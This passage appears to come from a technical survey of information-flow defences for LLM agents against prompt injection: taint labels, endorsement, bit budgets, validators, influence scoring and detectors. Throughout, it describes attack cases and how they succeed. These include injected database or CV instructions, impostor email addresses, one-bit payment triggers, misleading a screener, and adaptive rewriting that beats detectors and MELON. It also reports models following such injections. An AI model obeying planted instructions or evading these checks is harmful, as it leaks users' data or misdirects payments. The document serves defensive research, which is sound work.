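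Tracking can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never read the instruction, but its program put the summary into the request for the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the attacker.

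They also prove that, if agents can include tool results in their requests to one another, there will always be some user request for which untrusted text can change the system's plan. Their remedy splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 36.1% of runs without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with this remedy. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL.

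### When the planner has to read the text

These designs keep the planner from reading untrusted text, so a session needs to regain its privileges less often. If the planner cannot continue without the text, CaMeL still gives it no way to read the text during a run, and the task fails unless the program already allows for what the text contains. FIDES lets the planner read the text in that case, which taints the session.

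PFI can let the planner read untrusted text and keep its privileges. For example, if the user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, the planner can request the guide as instructions instead of data. PFI then shows the user the text and its source. If the user approves, PFI endorses the text and adds it to the planner's context. The planner then reads the guide with every tool still available, so if the user missed a malicious command, an attacker can direct a fully privileged agent.

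Hiding the guide after the planner has read it would not help, because the planner's later decisions may still reflect it. At that point, a design that isolates the planner does no more to help the session regain privileges than the basic planner does.

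## When may a value taken from untrusted text be treated as trusted?

An agent often needs one fact from a stranger's text before it can choose its next step, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Trusting the whole email would let the stranger direct the agent, so some designs trust only that fact. This is reasonable if every value the stranger could supply would be acceptable, or if fixed code can check the value against a record the stranger could not have written. Even a yes-or-no answer needs to meet one of these conditions, because it can be enough to release a payment.

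### Ordering answers by how much they can carry

In FIDES, the planner can ask a quarantined model a question about hidden text and specify the form of the answer. Constrained decoding, which stops a model from producing any token that would break a given format, guarantees that form. Costa and colleagues order the forms by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

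One approach records a value's form, such as yes-or-no or free text, in the label that marks it as trusted or untrusted. A yes-or-no answer about a stranger's email is still untrusted, but a policy can let it influence whether the agent takes a consequential action, while barring free text from the same email. The rationale is that a yes or no is unlikely to work as a prompt injection because it has no room for an instruction.

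They show how this works on the earlier task of checking three emails for a meeting request.

| The planner's call | What the planner sees | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the three emails | the name `#read_emails_0` | trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, yes or no | the name `#query_llm_0` | trusted |
| Inspect `#query_llm_0` | "yes" | untrusted, yes/no |
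| Ask the quarantined model to extract the event details | the name `#query_llm_1` | untrusted, yes/no |
| Create an event from `#query_llm_1` | confirmation | untrusted, yes/no |

If the answer is no, the planner stops after the third call. If the answer is yes, the ordinary integrity check would block the last call, because the planner has read something a stranger influenced. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers allows the call.

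However, the limit applies only to the decision to create an event. The details in `#query_llm_1` also come from the emails and can contain free text. The policy has to accept them too, so a stranger can still choose the meeting's time and invitees.

The planner can also give the quarantined model a list of actions to choose from, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a similar restriction. Its quarantined agent may pass the privileged agent only certain types of data, including a choice from a finite list, but not free text.

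Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. The FIDES results therefore don't show how many of the benchmark's 20 data-dependent tasks this feature would recover, or whether it would let any attacks through.

### Adding up the bits

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice among eight categories at most 3. If an agent sorts ten emails into eight categories and an attacker wrote all ten, the attacker can produce any of 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ results, or about 1.07 billion. This gives the attacker up to 30 bits of influence over what the planner reads, enough to encode any nine-digit number. An attacker who wrote only one of the emails has at most 3 bits.

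The labels in FIDES can't record how many yes-or-no answers from untrusted text a context contains. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a context with thirty answers has the same label as a context with one. A policy that accepts each answer because it is small will therefore accept any number of them.

In *Trident* (2026), as in FIDES, the agent's planner sends questions about hidden text to a model that has no tools. Unlike the FIDES planner, it cannot choose to read the text directly. Ordinary code, called the reference monitor, counts each answer against a cumulative budget before showing it to the planner.

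| Question about the hidden text | Bits charged |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of k categories? | log₂ k |
| Which of n candidates, if any? | log₂(n + 1) |
| How many, up to N? | log₂(N + 1) |
| Extract or write text that stays hidden from the planner | 0 |

In one example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email that the user's manager forwarded. The planner asks whether the email contains an invoice (1 bit) and which of three known vendors sent it (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits). The invoice amount stays hidden from the planner and uses none of the bit budget. The number of bits deducted depends on the possible answers, not the answer given, so the remaining budget reveals nothing further about the email.

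Success and failure messages can carry information too. If hidden data could affect whether a call succeeds, the monitor counts one bit against a second budget for reporting the outcome. Otherwise an attacker could influence the planner by making some calls fail.

Let β be the budget for answers and σ the budget for these outcomes. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay fixed, an attacker can cause at most this many different runs:

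number of observable runs ≤ 2^(β + σ)

If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the run, which consists of the planner's requests, the replies it receives and the calls the monitor carries out. The run does not include the contents of hidden text, so an attacker may still change the body of a message the agent sends.

The bound is loose in practice. The paper's benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. Depending on the model, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for outcomes. Even 24 bits in total would allow about 16.8 million different runs. Most of these might be harmless, but the bound doesn't show how many are.

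The budgets also contributed nothing to the main security results, because the researchers set them too high to run out. Replaying the runs with GPT-4.1 under a 32-bit cap on each budget reduced successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1%, assuming the user granted every approval request. It also reduced task completion under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. These are estimates, since a planner that could see a smaller budget might have asked fewer questions.

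Hiding the text had a clearer effect. The planner never saw more than 46 consecutive characters of the injected text, and the longer pieces it saw also appeared in runs without an attack or in its own requests. An undefended agent typically saw 376 to 400 of an injection's 428 characters. On AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent tasks, *Trident* completed 52.7–64.4% of attacked runs, while CaMeL and FIDES, run without approvals, completed 13.7–21.9%. But *Trident* could also ask for approvals, and the researchers granted all of them, so short answers account for only part of this difference.

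### When one bit is too much

Bits measure how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how much harm each outcome does. An answer that decides whether the agent pays an invoice carries one bit, the same as an answer that decides whether an email goes into the "newsletters" folder. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that a single bit can be enough to steer the planner into the branch an attacker wants.

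For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a supplier once the supplier confirms delivery. The quarantined model reads the supplier's email and answers yes or no. A dishonest supplier can trigger the payment just by writing that the goods have arrived. The email doesn't need to contain an injection, because the model can read it correctly and still give the planner a false answer.

A designer should therefore judge a list of allowed values by its worst option. A choice among eight folders may be safe to endorse, but a choice between "archive" and "pay" is not, even though it carries only one bit of information rather than three.

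*Trident* limits the payments each answer can lead to. In the caterer example, the policy permits one payment of at most $5,000, and the account number must come from the company's vendor records. An email can influence which of the three vendors the agent pays, but it can't supply a new account. The amount still comes from the email, so a false invoice could cause a payment of up to $5,000 to a real vendor.

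### Endorsing a value in a program

FIDES writes its exception into the policy, so the exception applies to every answer of the right type. Garby and colleagues point out that an auditor looking at a run can't tell whether the designer meant to allow a value that passed. In LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, a program has to name each value it endorses.

In one example, an agent replies to an email and uses the email's category as the subject line. The tool for sending email requires a trusted subject. A quarantined model chooses the category from a fixed list, and the program endorses the choice before passing it to the tool.

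The expression `endorse t v` returns the value v with the integrity of the target label t. Let I and C be the integrity and confidentiality parts of a label, and let pc be the label of everything that influenced whether the program reached this line. The result has the label

pc ⊔ (I(t), C(v))

Its integrity is therefore I(pc) ⊔ I(t), and its confidentiality is C(pc) ⊔ C(v). With "trusted" as the target, the rule gives these results:

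| Label of pc | Label of the value | Label after `endorse` |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | untrusted, public | trusted, public |
| trusted, public | untrusted, secret | trusted, secret |
| untrusted, public | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |

In the last row, the `endorse` command runs but the value stays untrusted, because joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. This happens when a model writes code after reading a stranger's email. The code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, so a tainted session can't make its data trusted by putting an `endorse` command in code it writes.

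The order of the commands matters for the same reason. Suppose a program should endorse a value only if it appears on a fixed list. If the program checks the untrusted value first, the branch that follows depends on untrusted data, and an `endorse` inside it does nothing. Garby and colleagues therefore endorse a copy first:

`w := endorse(v)`

`if w is on the list, return w; otherwise return v`

A value that is not on the list is returned as untrusted, and tools that require trusted data will reject it. The log₂ n limit holds only if the list is fixed in advance. Garby and colleagues have not proved a formal bound on the information that passes through this construction.

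The rule has a weakness because one endorsement can enable others. If a program endorses a stranger's text and later runs code built from it, that code has a trusted pc, so its own `endorse` commands work. Garby and colleagues describe an optional safeguard that adds an "endorsed" mark to the label. Under this safeguard, code written by the model can endorse data only through a library function, which adds the mark and stops the program if the value already has one.

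### Why endorsing integrity cannot leak secrets

The second row of the table shows that endorsing a secret leaves it secret. Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for secrets in whole programs, including programs that run code written by a language model, except that an observer may learn something from whether the program finishes. The result holds whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses.

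Language models produce random outputs, so the theorem compares the probabilities of results instead of single results. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the program fails to finish when it starts with two different secrets. If Δ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities for public results, then

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

With failure rates of 2% and 4%, for example, Δ is at most 0.03. If the program always finishes, the probabilities are identical. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

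The guarantee is about labels, so it protects real secrets only if the developer labels data correctly and every tool that sends data out checks the data's confidentiality. Under the looser rule that Kolluri and colleagues use for such tools, a bad endorsement can still lead to a leak. LLMbda also lets programs endorse data that is both untrusted and secret, which nonmalleable information flow forbids. If a developer added a declassification command, the password-checker problem could return.

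### Endorsements written into the plan

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, writes its endorsements before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a file, the planner writes a program that reads the file, has a quarantined model extract the account number and amount, endorses both, and makes the payment. The planner tests its program on invented data before running it on the real file.

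The decision to endorse therefore comes from a trusted context, as robust declassification requires. A stranger can't add an endorsement or apply an existing one to a different part of the file, but may be able to choose the account number. A ten-digit number carries about 33 bits of information, and restricting it to a fixed list of acceptable values would defeat the purpose of reading it from the file. Garby and colleagues say the endorsement is justified by the user's request, which tells the agent to rely on the file.

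They measured the benefit of endorsement by running the agent with and without it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. The table gives the percentage of runs completed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and condition | With endorsement | Without endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus, no attack | 75.0 ± 20.0 | 62.5 ± 24.2 |
| Qwen3.7-plus, under attack | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 60.2 ± 7.2 |
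| MiMo-v2.5, no attack | 64.6 ± 22.0 | 54.2 ± 23.3 |
| MiMo-v2.5, under attack | 59.5 ± 6.2 | 56.2 ± 6.8 |

Without attacks, endorsement added six completed runs out of 48 for Qwen3.7-plus and five for MiMo-v2.5. The intervals overlap widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Endorsement almost certainly helps somewhat, because three of the tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file, and the label checks prevent this without endorsement. Under attack, the gain shrank to about three percentage points.

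Most of the 1,296 attacks on Randori had little chance of succeeding. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would not contain. In the remaining 423 runs, the program could have served the attacker's purpose. Two of these harder attacks succeeded, both when the agent used GPT-5.2. With that model, the agent resisted 139 of the 141 harder attacks it faced, or 98.6% (95% confidence interval 90–99.8%).

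Both successful attacks used the file replacement described earlier, and the endorsement worked as designed. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks outside what information-flow control can prevent, because it could block them only by blocking the legitimate payment too. They also acknowledge that nothing stops a careless planner from endorsing too much.

### Comparing a value with trusted records

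Checking a value against an independent record can catch a false account number or address that restricting the answer's format would miss. Seip and colleagues built such checks, called validators, into SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent hides untrusted parts of the screen from its planner, and a quarantined model extracts values from those parts.

In one test of SA-CUA, the user asks the agent to send a confidential sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong. The inbox contains a message from an attacker using an address similar to hers. The quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and a rule that accepts only valid email addresses would let it through. SA-CUA instead compares the result with the address in the user's contact book.

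Each validator works in two steps. First, a component that never sees the extracted value uses trusted sources, such as the user's request, a contact book or an official registry, to work out what to expect. Ordinary code then compares the value with this expectation. If they match, the value becomes trusted and the planner can read it; otherwise it stays hidden.

Seip and colleagues use a fixed comparison rather than a second model, because text in the value could persuade a model to accept it. For instance, a package name could include a claim that it is the right package. With a fixed comparison, an attacker can make the check fail but can't get an unexpected value accepted.

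The attacker's remaining choice depends on the validator's expectation. If the validator expects Lisa Wong's address, the attacker can only cause a failure. If it accepts any address in a contact book of 500 people, the attacker has about 9 bits of choice and could have the report sent to the wrong colleague. The expectation should therefore come from the user's request wherever possible.

Commands need a more detailed check than a rule about permitted characters, because no such rule would allow `sudo apt-get install -y htop` and block `rm -f ~/BankStatement.pdf`. SA-CUA splits a command into its program, options and arguments, and checks each part separately. It rejects anything it can't analyse, including loops and unknown programs.

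Seip and colleagues tested 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value the agent needs with another of the same type. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, 43.6% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in at least one of three runs. With GPT-5.6-Luna, 38.5% succeeded in a single run. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA, which completed 50.9% of the tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 69.2% with GPT-5.6-Luna. The unprotected agent completed 53.4% and 60.3%, respectively.

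The experiment doesn't directly show that validators stop attacks that type limits alone would let through. CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for operating computers, limits answers only by type, and it also let no attacks through. But it completed only 18.8% and 29.5% of the tasks, so it may often have failed before it could use the attacker's value.

Some of these substitutions still work on recent models. In a small test of ten difficult attacks, Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 sent the sales report to an impostor in two of them.

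A validator is only as reliable as the records it checks values against. SA-CUA treats GitHub as an authority on software repositories, although anyone can publish there, because some tasks have no better source. It also checks values against what the planner model learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date.

Some facts have no independent record. If the user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence. On 99 ordinary web tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed about 50%, compared with more than 90% for the unprotected agent. Seip and colleagues attribute part of this gap to information that the agent could not verify. In a separate test, SA-CUA hid more than half of the trusted items on screen, and hiding trusted items probably also lowered its completion rate.

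*Trident*'s payment rule takes the account number directly from the vendor record and ignores the one in the email, so it doesn't need to compare them. Untrusted text may still influence the payment by determining which record the agent looks up. The monitor therefore treats even a trusted field as untrusted until it has accounted for that influence.

### A separate permission for each value

Even a correct check, such as a Perl pattern match, may justify only one use of a value. For example, finding an address in the contact book may justify sending a sales report to it, but not a password.

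In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) suggests, as future work, treating each downgrade as a permission that an auditor can inspect. Each permission would apply to a particular value or transformation instead of lowering labels throughout the session. For example, it might allow the agent to use one date from one email in one calendar event. The validator that issues these permissions would have to run outside the language model and resist manipulation.

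*Trident* already does something similar for tool calls. After the agent looks up a vendor, the monitor creates a rule that allows one payment to that vendor's account and records which tool, record and field supplied the account number. The rule expires after that payment. The invoice amount stays labeled as untrusted throughout, and the rule accepts it only if it is below the cap.

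## Can a filter or an analysis of influence clear the taint?

Checks on single values help when an agent needs one fact from untrusted text. For longer text, designers have tried clearing the taint when a filter detects no attack, or when an analysis indicates that the text did not affect the model's output. Either result can be wrong, and an attacker can search for cases where it is. The strongest method discards the model's original answer and generates a new one from trusted inputs alone. The new answer is trusted, but the session that read the untrusted text stays tainted.

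### Harmless text and irrelevant text

"This text is harmless" and "this text made no difference" are separate claims, and they justify different things. An honest email proposing a meeting at 3 pm contains no attack, but it affects what the agent puts in the calendar. A hostile email can contain an attack and have no effect on what the agent does.

The program can endorse a harmless email, so reading it need not taint the session. But if the program finds only that an email didn't affect one answer, it can treat that answer as trusted, but not the session. The email is still in the context and may affect the next answer, so the program has to repeat the analysis for each answer.

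To show that content is harmless, a filter also has to check for more than hidden instructions, because even a perfect injection detector would pass an invoice with a forged account number.

### Regenerating an answer from trusted inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, replace the conservative join rule with a more permissive one. An answer takes only the labels of the documents that the model needed to write it. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, their program works as follows:

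1. It runs the model on all the documents and keeps the answer.
2. It removes the untrusted documents and measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the rest.
3. If the answer is still nearly as likely, it runs the model again on the trusted documents alone.
4. It returns the new answer with a trusted label and discards the original.

Step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model. If the model gives the n tokens of the answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

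perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The program drops the untrusted documents if doing so raises perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted source gives 8.4 million, an untrusted one gives around 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. Suppose the model gives each token of that answer a probability of 0.8 with both sources and 0.7 with the trusted one alone. Perplexity then rises by 0.18, from 1.25 to 1.43. With λ at 0.2, the value in the paper's agent test, the program drops the untrusted source. If the probability fell to 0.5 instead, perplexity would rise to 2 and the answer would stay untrusted.

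Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with two sizes of Llama-2. The news and agent rows below cover only cases where the trusted source was enough to answer the question.

| Test | What counts as success | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 questions on invented personal records, with 14 documents each | finds exactly the smallest sufficient sets of documents | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 647 questions on pairs of news articles | gives the answer a trusted label | 56.7% | 39.3% |
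| 20 agent conversations | gives the answer a trusted label | 85% | 95% |

The program also wrongly relabelled some outputs as trusted. With the smaller model, 22.7% of the news answers it relabelled had needed the untrusted article, and with the larger model, 18.6% had. In the agent test, the corresponding figures were 5.6% and 9.5%.

These mistakes make answers worse, but they don't put a stranger's words into a trusted answer, because the model wrote the new answer without those words in its context. A score offers weaker protection because it evaluates an answer that the model wrote with the stranger's text in its context. If the score is wrong, the program labels the attacker's output as trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues relate their method to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level.

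An attacker can still use distracting text to stop the program from clearing an answer. The text may change the original answer so much that the trusted documents no longer support it, so it stays untrusted.

### Masking the history before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to every step of an agent's run. A screener picks out the parts of the history that the next step needs, and the program joins their labels. The program then masks every part whose label isn't at or below the joined label, and the model uses what remains to choose its next tool call. If the tool's policy doesn't accept the joined label, the program asks the user.

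The paper offers two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history, divided into numbered regions, and lists the regions that matter. The other uses a small open model to measure how strongly a provisional reply by the agent attends to each region, and a small neural network turns the measurements into a yes or no. This network was right 81% of the time on test data.

In 629 AgentDojo test cases with GPT-4o, the system stopped every attack that violated its policy. It refused suspicious calls instead of asking a user, so the results include every task that failed because of a refusal. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the model judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. Under attack, it fell by less than 1% with the judge and about 3% with the screener. Completion was much lower on the Slack suite, at 22% with the judge and 33% with the screener, because many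 of its tasks require the agent to act on what an untrusted web page contains.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data to measure how often the system asks for approval at the wrong time. The judge asked needlessly in 8.1% of them and the attention screener in 16.2%, compared with 29.7% for an agent that asks about every call. Each screener also failed to ask when it should have in 10.8% of the tasks. In those cases, masking still kept the private data from leaking, but the agent may have lacked information it needed. On banking tasks, screening roughly doubled the cost and running time.

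### What the choice of inputs can still carry

Masking hides untrusted text from the model, but whoever wrote that text may still influence what the program masks. The RTBAS screener reads the whole history, including the untrusted parts. Siddiqui and colleagues' program compares the trusted documents with an answer that the untrusted documents influenced.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier the monthly fee in their contract, unless a customer has emailed to report a fault. A customer has done so, but the supplier's email misleads the screener into treating all the emails as irrelevant, so the program masks them. The model then sees only the request and the contract, both trusted, and may make the payment with a trusted label even though the supplier's email caused the complaint to be hidden.

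With two labels, the choice of whether to mask carries at most one bit per step. Over ten steps, a stranger could in principle choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of masking. With 14 separately labelled documents, as in the test on personal records, choosing one subset of them can carry up to 14 bits. Robust declassification forbids this kind of influence. A budget like the one in *Trident* could limit the total number of bits, but not the harm a single bit can do.

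A program can close this channel by fixing the choice in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if the label an answer needs is already known, the program can skip the search and give the model only documents at or below that label. The question must also be trusted. If the agent wrote it after reading a stranger's email, the email can influence the new answer through the question.

### Scoring how much a passage mattered

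Regeneration requires extra model calls and can lose useful information, so some researchers instead try to measure a passage's influence on the original answer. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), from Columbia University, is one such method. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the model's next token would reveal about small random changes to the passage's embeddings. If the changes barely shift the next token's probabilities, little information flows from the passage to that token.

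Let τ be the size (variance) of the random changes. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in different directions. The score is

GIF = ½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

The paper includes a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that the true flow is at most this score plus an error that becomes negligible relative to τ as τ approaches zero. In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and obeys it. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the injected passage, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

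To test the method, Štorek and colleagues ranked the tokens in each run by score and counted how many of the top 50 belonged to the injection or the private data. They then checked how well that count separated runs that broke the policy from those that did not. In the table, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each figure is an average over six models.

| Benchmark | GIF | Attention, as in RTBAS |
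|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy leaks) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly does better than attention, but the count relies on the benchmark's knowledge of which tokens are hostile, which a deployed system doesn't have. In a more realistic version, GIF highlights up to three influential passages and a language model decides whether to allow the action. These judges scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as the same models reading the whole run, and used up to 73% fewer tokens. The final decision still depends on a model judging text that an attacker may have written.

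The proof doesn't justify clearing taint either. It covers tiny changes to the email the sender actually wrote, but an attacker can write a completely different email. The calculation also holds the rest of the context fixed, including anything the model has already written, so an email's direct score could be low even if the email changed the reasoning that determined the action.

A third problem follows from the formula. Suppose the next token is either "pay", with probability p, or "wait", and an email can shift the balance between their raw scores at rate g. There is then a single sensitivity:

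λ = p(1 − p)g²

At p = 0.5 the score is 0.25g², but at p = 0.999 it is about 0.001g², 250 times smaller. An email that makes the model almost certain to pay can therefore score lower than one that leaves the probability at 0.5. Ranking passages within a run avoids some of this problem, but some passage always ranks first, so a ranking can't show that no untrusted passage mattered.

### Auditing a finished run

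NeuroTaint, the system that Cai, Wen and colleagues describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for influence after the agent has finished. It records what the agent read, saved to memory, retrieved and did, and keeps the links between them across sessions. For each consequential action, it then looks for traces of every untrusted source that could have reached it:

- a unique marker that NeuroTaint had added to the source text
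- overlapping strings of characters
- similar meaning, when it compares the action with the whole source
- similar meaning, when it compares the action with one passage of a long source

If it finds none of these, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have acted the same way with a neutral placeholder in place of the source. If the prediction is no, it counts the source as an influence, though the prediction may be wrong either way.

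Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios built around 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influences the agent's action in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 cases (6.5%) and raised a false alarm in 16 of the other 200 (8%). The misses were concentrated in cases where the agent had reworded the source.

| Evidence needed to find the influence | Cases | Missed |
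|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 0 |
| Overlapping text | 45 | 0 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 10 |
| One passage of a long source | 15 | 0 |
| Effect on the decision only | 40 | 3 |

A baseline modelled on FIDES did far worse, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms. The right comparison for clearing taint, though, is a rule that treats everything after an untrusted read as tainted and keeps the labels on saved data. That rule would miss none of the 200 cases but would flag many of the harmless ones. Using NeuroTaint to clear taint would mean accepting its 13 misses in return for fewer false alarms.

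Adding a reviewer makes this trade-off more severe. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also about 8 real cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini dismissed about 61 real cases.

Because the audit comes after the action, it can't prevent a bad payment. It is better suited to finding out which source caused one.

### Detectors and cleaners

An injection detector is a separate model that reads text and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks, so they can do well on a fixed collection of similar attacks. But doing well on that collection is only weak evidence that a detector can stop an attacker who knows the detector and keeps rewriting the attack until it passes.

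Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran that harder test on 12 defences, including four detectors. A language model repeatedly rewrote each injection using feedback from the detector, including its confidence score. The resulting attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors.

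Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary workplace text, so a detector could not have caught them without also flagging a lot of legitimate email. Combining several detectors did not solve this because the attacker could search for text that passed all of them.

The same study attacked a defence called MELON, which tests for influence by running the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the tool results. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% when the attacker did. The attacker only had to find text that affected the first run but not the second. The question NeuroTaint puts to a language model relies on a similar comparison, so a similar attack might defeat it.

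A detector can do well on standard benchmarks and still miss most attacks on other data, even when the attackers don't adapt. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Attention Tracker, which detects attacks by looking for shifts in the model's attention. It separated attacks from benign text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but missed 69% of attacks on another dataset and all of them once the attackers adapted. They also note that RTBAS has been tested only against fixed attacks. Its masking should hold up better than a detector would, but nobody has measured how much an attacker could gain by misleading the screener.

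Cleaners try to make text safe instead of judging it. Some delete suspected instructions, but they leave in any that their detector misses. Others paraphrase the whole text to try to disrupt any injection. Zhong and colleagues regard such methods as heuristics that a determined attacker can get around. A paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning, so it will keep a false account number and may keep a plausible request. Nasr and colleagues did not include a cleaner among their 12 defences, so their figures don't measure how often one fails. The cleaned text still derives from untrusted text, so it keeps its untrusted label until something endorses it.

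### What a 1% miss rate means

An invented example shows the case for clearing taint with a filter. A company receives 10,000 outside emails a month, 10 of them hostile. Its filter misses 1% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones.

| | Honest emails | Hostile emails |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 9,990 | 10 |
| Flagged | 200 | 9.9 |
| Cleared | 9,790 | 0.1 |

The filter clears about 98% of the mail, so most sessions that read one email would keep their privileges and the user would get far fewer approval requests. Only about one cleared email in 98,000 is hostile, so the company would wrongly clear one every ten months, and even then the model might not follow its instructions.

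These figures assume that attackers send their emails without regard to the filter. If an attacker can keep trying and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Real attempts aren't independent, since some targets resist every variation. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, tested without a separate filter. Attacks on it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Repetition helped attackers less than the simple formula predicts, but a hundred attempts still made success likely.

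Limiting the number of emails from each sender doesn't solve this. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test variations privately and send only one that passes. If the filter gives the same verdict each time, that email is certain to get through. The 1% miss rate doesn't predict this attacker's success, because it was an average over attacks that somebody else chose.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A program can get that benefit without clearing any labels, by withholding flagged emails from the agent and letting unflagged ones taint the session as usual. This doesn't reduce interruptions, though. To reduce them, the program has to let the filter remove restrictions, and the operator has to accept that a patient attacker will sometimes get through. That risk may be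 reasonable for a private calendar entry that the user can delete, but it is much harder to justify for a payment.

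## Can a person clear the taint?

A person can keep a session clean by endorsing untrusted text before the planner reads it, and the agent can then act on that text with all its privileges. Approving a single action lets only that action through and leaves the session tainted. Endorsing text usually interrupts the person less often, but one mistake can expose every later action. In studies of approval prompts, people often allowed things they should have refused, and no known study has tested how well people judge text before endorsing it.

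### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email, labeled untrusted, with a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, the session becomes tainted and the user has to approve ten separate calls. If the user endorses the email first, the program relabels it as trusted and the agent completes all ten items without asking again.

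Suppose instead that an attacker has added an eleventh item telling the agent to forward the user's contracts to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user would see a request to send contracts to a stranger and could refuse it while allowing the other ten. With endorsement, the user can only catch the item before the agent starts. If the user skims the list and agrees, the agent may forward the contracts without asking again. The email also stays in the context with a trusted label, so it can influence unrelated work later in the session.

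An action can be easier to judge than the text that led to it. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The agent proposes to buy cocoa powder, icing sugar and desiccated coconut. The user can check that list at a glance. The user would have to check all the text on the recipe page to endorse it, and that would save only one approval.

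Ten approvals aren't necessarily safer than one endorsement, because someone who has just approved nine routine requests may approve the tenth out of habit, but might read a single request carefully.

A person could also clear a tainted session by endorsing every untrusted item it has read. The program could then recompute the labels, and whatever the model had written since reading those items would become trusted too. But the user would have to inspect them all, and the request to do so might come from a session that a stranger already controls. The agent that Kolluri and colleagues built doesn't offer this option. It asks for endorsement only when it is about to read untrusted text, and any taint it accepts is permanent.

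### Choosing between endorsement and taint

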